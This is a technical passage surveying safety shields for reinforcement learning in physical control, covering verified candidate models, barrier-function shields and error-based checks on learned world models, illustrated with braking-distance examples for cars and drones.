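*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) begins with several candidate models. Each comes with a rule for choosing actions and a proof that the rule keeps the system safe if the model is right. A theorem prover, a program that checks every step, has verified each proof. The agent may take only actions that all the rules allow. After each step, it discards every model that is inconsistent with what it just observed.

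For a car approaching a wall, the rule might be that the distance to the wall must exceed $v^2/2B$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $B$ is its deceleration under full braking. Suppose the candidate values for $B$ are 2, 5 and 8 m/s². At 20 m/s these require 100, 40 and 25 metres, so a car 110 metres from the wall can hold its speed for only half a second. If it brakes fully for one second instead, its speed drops to 18, 15 or 12 m/s, depending on which value is right. A measured speed of 15 m/s leaves only $B = 5$. The car is now 92.5 metres from the wall and needs 22.5 metres to stop.

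Short braking tests like this are useful in themselves, and one version of the algorithm selects them by favouring safe actions for which the models predict different outcomes. Fulton and Platzer prove that this version eventually eliminates every wrong model, provided that in each state some safe action can distinguish that model from the true one.

Because writing a separate proof for each model would be slow, Fulton and Platzer provide programs that change a model, for example by adding noise or making an obstacle move, and adapt the rule and the proof to match. They tested this approach on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the approach had no crashes, while an earlier method by the same researchers had 204.

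The safety theorem assumes that one of the initial models is accurate. If the true deceleration is 1.5 m/s², the car in the example needs 133 metres to stop and has only 110, so it would hit the wall even if it braked at once. One second of braking would contradict all three models, leaving the published algorithm with none. The algorithm allows any action unless a remaining model predicts that it is unsafe, so it would then allow every action. A designer would have to add a rule for this case, such as continuing to brake as hard as possible.

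A theorem prover would probably have caught the reasoning error in Goodall's road task, but it cannot check whether any of the models describes the real car.

A discarded model may later become correct, for instance when the wind turns or the machine picks up a load. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps all the candidates, up to 250,000 of them, and ranks them by how well they predicted the last few steps. Its shield requires an action to satisfy a control barrier condition under every model whose recent error is within some tolerance of the best model's. In simulations with sudden wind reversals and an unknown load, a quadrotor using this method reached the goal safely from every starting point, while the comparison methods succeeded in between 0% and 88% of cases. The paper also reports runs on a small real drone and a model race car.

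Their proof does not require the true model to be among the candidates, only that at every moment at least one retained model is at least as pessimistic about safety as the truth. The tolerance needed to retain such a model is unknown, so AL-Sunni and colleagues choose the tolerance by experiment. A tolerance large enough to retain every candidate would be certain to retain such a model, but measurements would then have no effect, and the shield would stay as cautious as it was before collecting any.

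### Checking a model learned from images

A neural network that learns from camera images compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how this list will change. It has no braking constant for the designer to vary. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares each prediction with the latent state computed from the next image. Large recent errors widen the range of states that the shield treats as possible, and the shield evaluates each action by the worst state in that range.

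In one of Cao and Bansal's simulations, a car drove onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Several earlier shields let it hit an obstacle. One of them relied on disagreement among networks, which stayed low throughout the patch because the networks had all learned from the same normal roads and made the same mistake. But the prediction error rose as soon as the car reached the patch, and Cao and Bansal's shield steered it away in time. SPiDR and the practical version of SOOPER also use disagreement among networks to measure uncertainty.

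In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) had earlier used errors in the shield's safety predictions to adjust the threshold at which a learned backup policy takes over. They reported fewer violations than with a fixed threshold, and they describe their guarantee as soft. Cao and Bansal argue that those errors can stay small when the model is wrong, because they measure whether the safety predictions agree with one another, not whether they match the real environment.

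Cao and Bansal's guarantee is also limited. It bounds the share of steps at which the prediction error exceeds the range the shield allowed for. With tolerances of 10% and 5%, an adaptation rate of 0.05 and a run of 1,000 steps, the bound is about 17% of steps, and a single such step can cause a car to crash. The guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs used to set the largest permitted range, so it doesn't cover a run over a slippery patch if those runs contained no slippery roads.

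When the shield detects an error, it switches control to a backup policy that was trained in the same faulty model. The policy still worked on the slippery patch because steering away is sensible at either speed. If the model had been wrong about steering, the policy might have turned the car towards the obstacle.

A check made during a run can detect an error only after the machine encounters it, so the machine needs enough room to recover. If a car travelling at 100 km/h first detects ice 60 metres from a wall, it will hit the wall. Careful drivers on a winter road try the brakes gently at low speed. At 20 km/h, a car stops in about 2 metres on a dry road and 8 metres on ice, so a shield could test which surface the car is on with 10 metres of empty road. It could repeat this test at the start of every trip, although that would not reveal a patch of ice further along.
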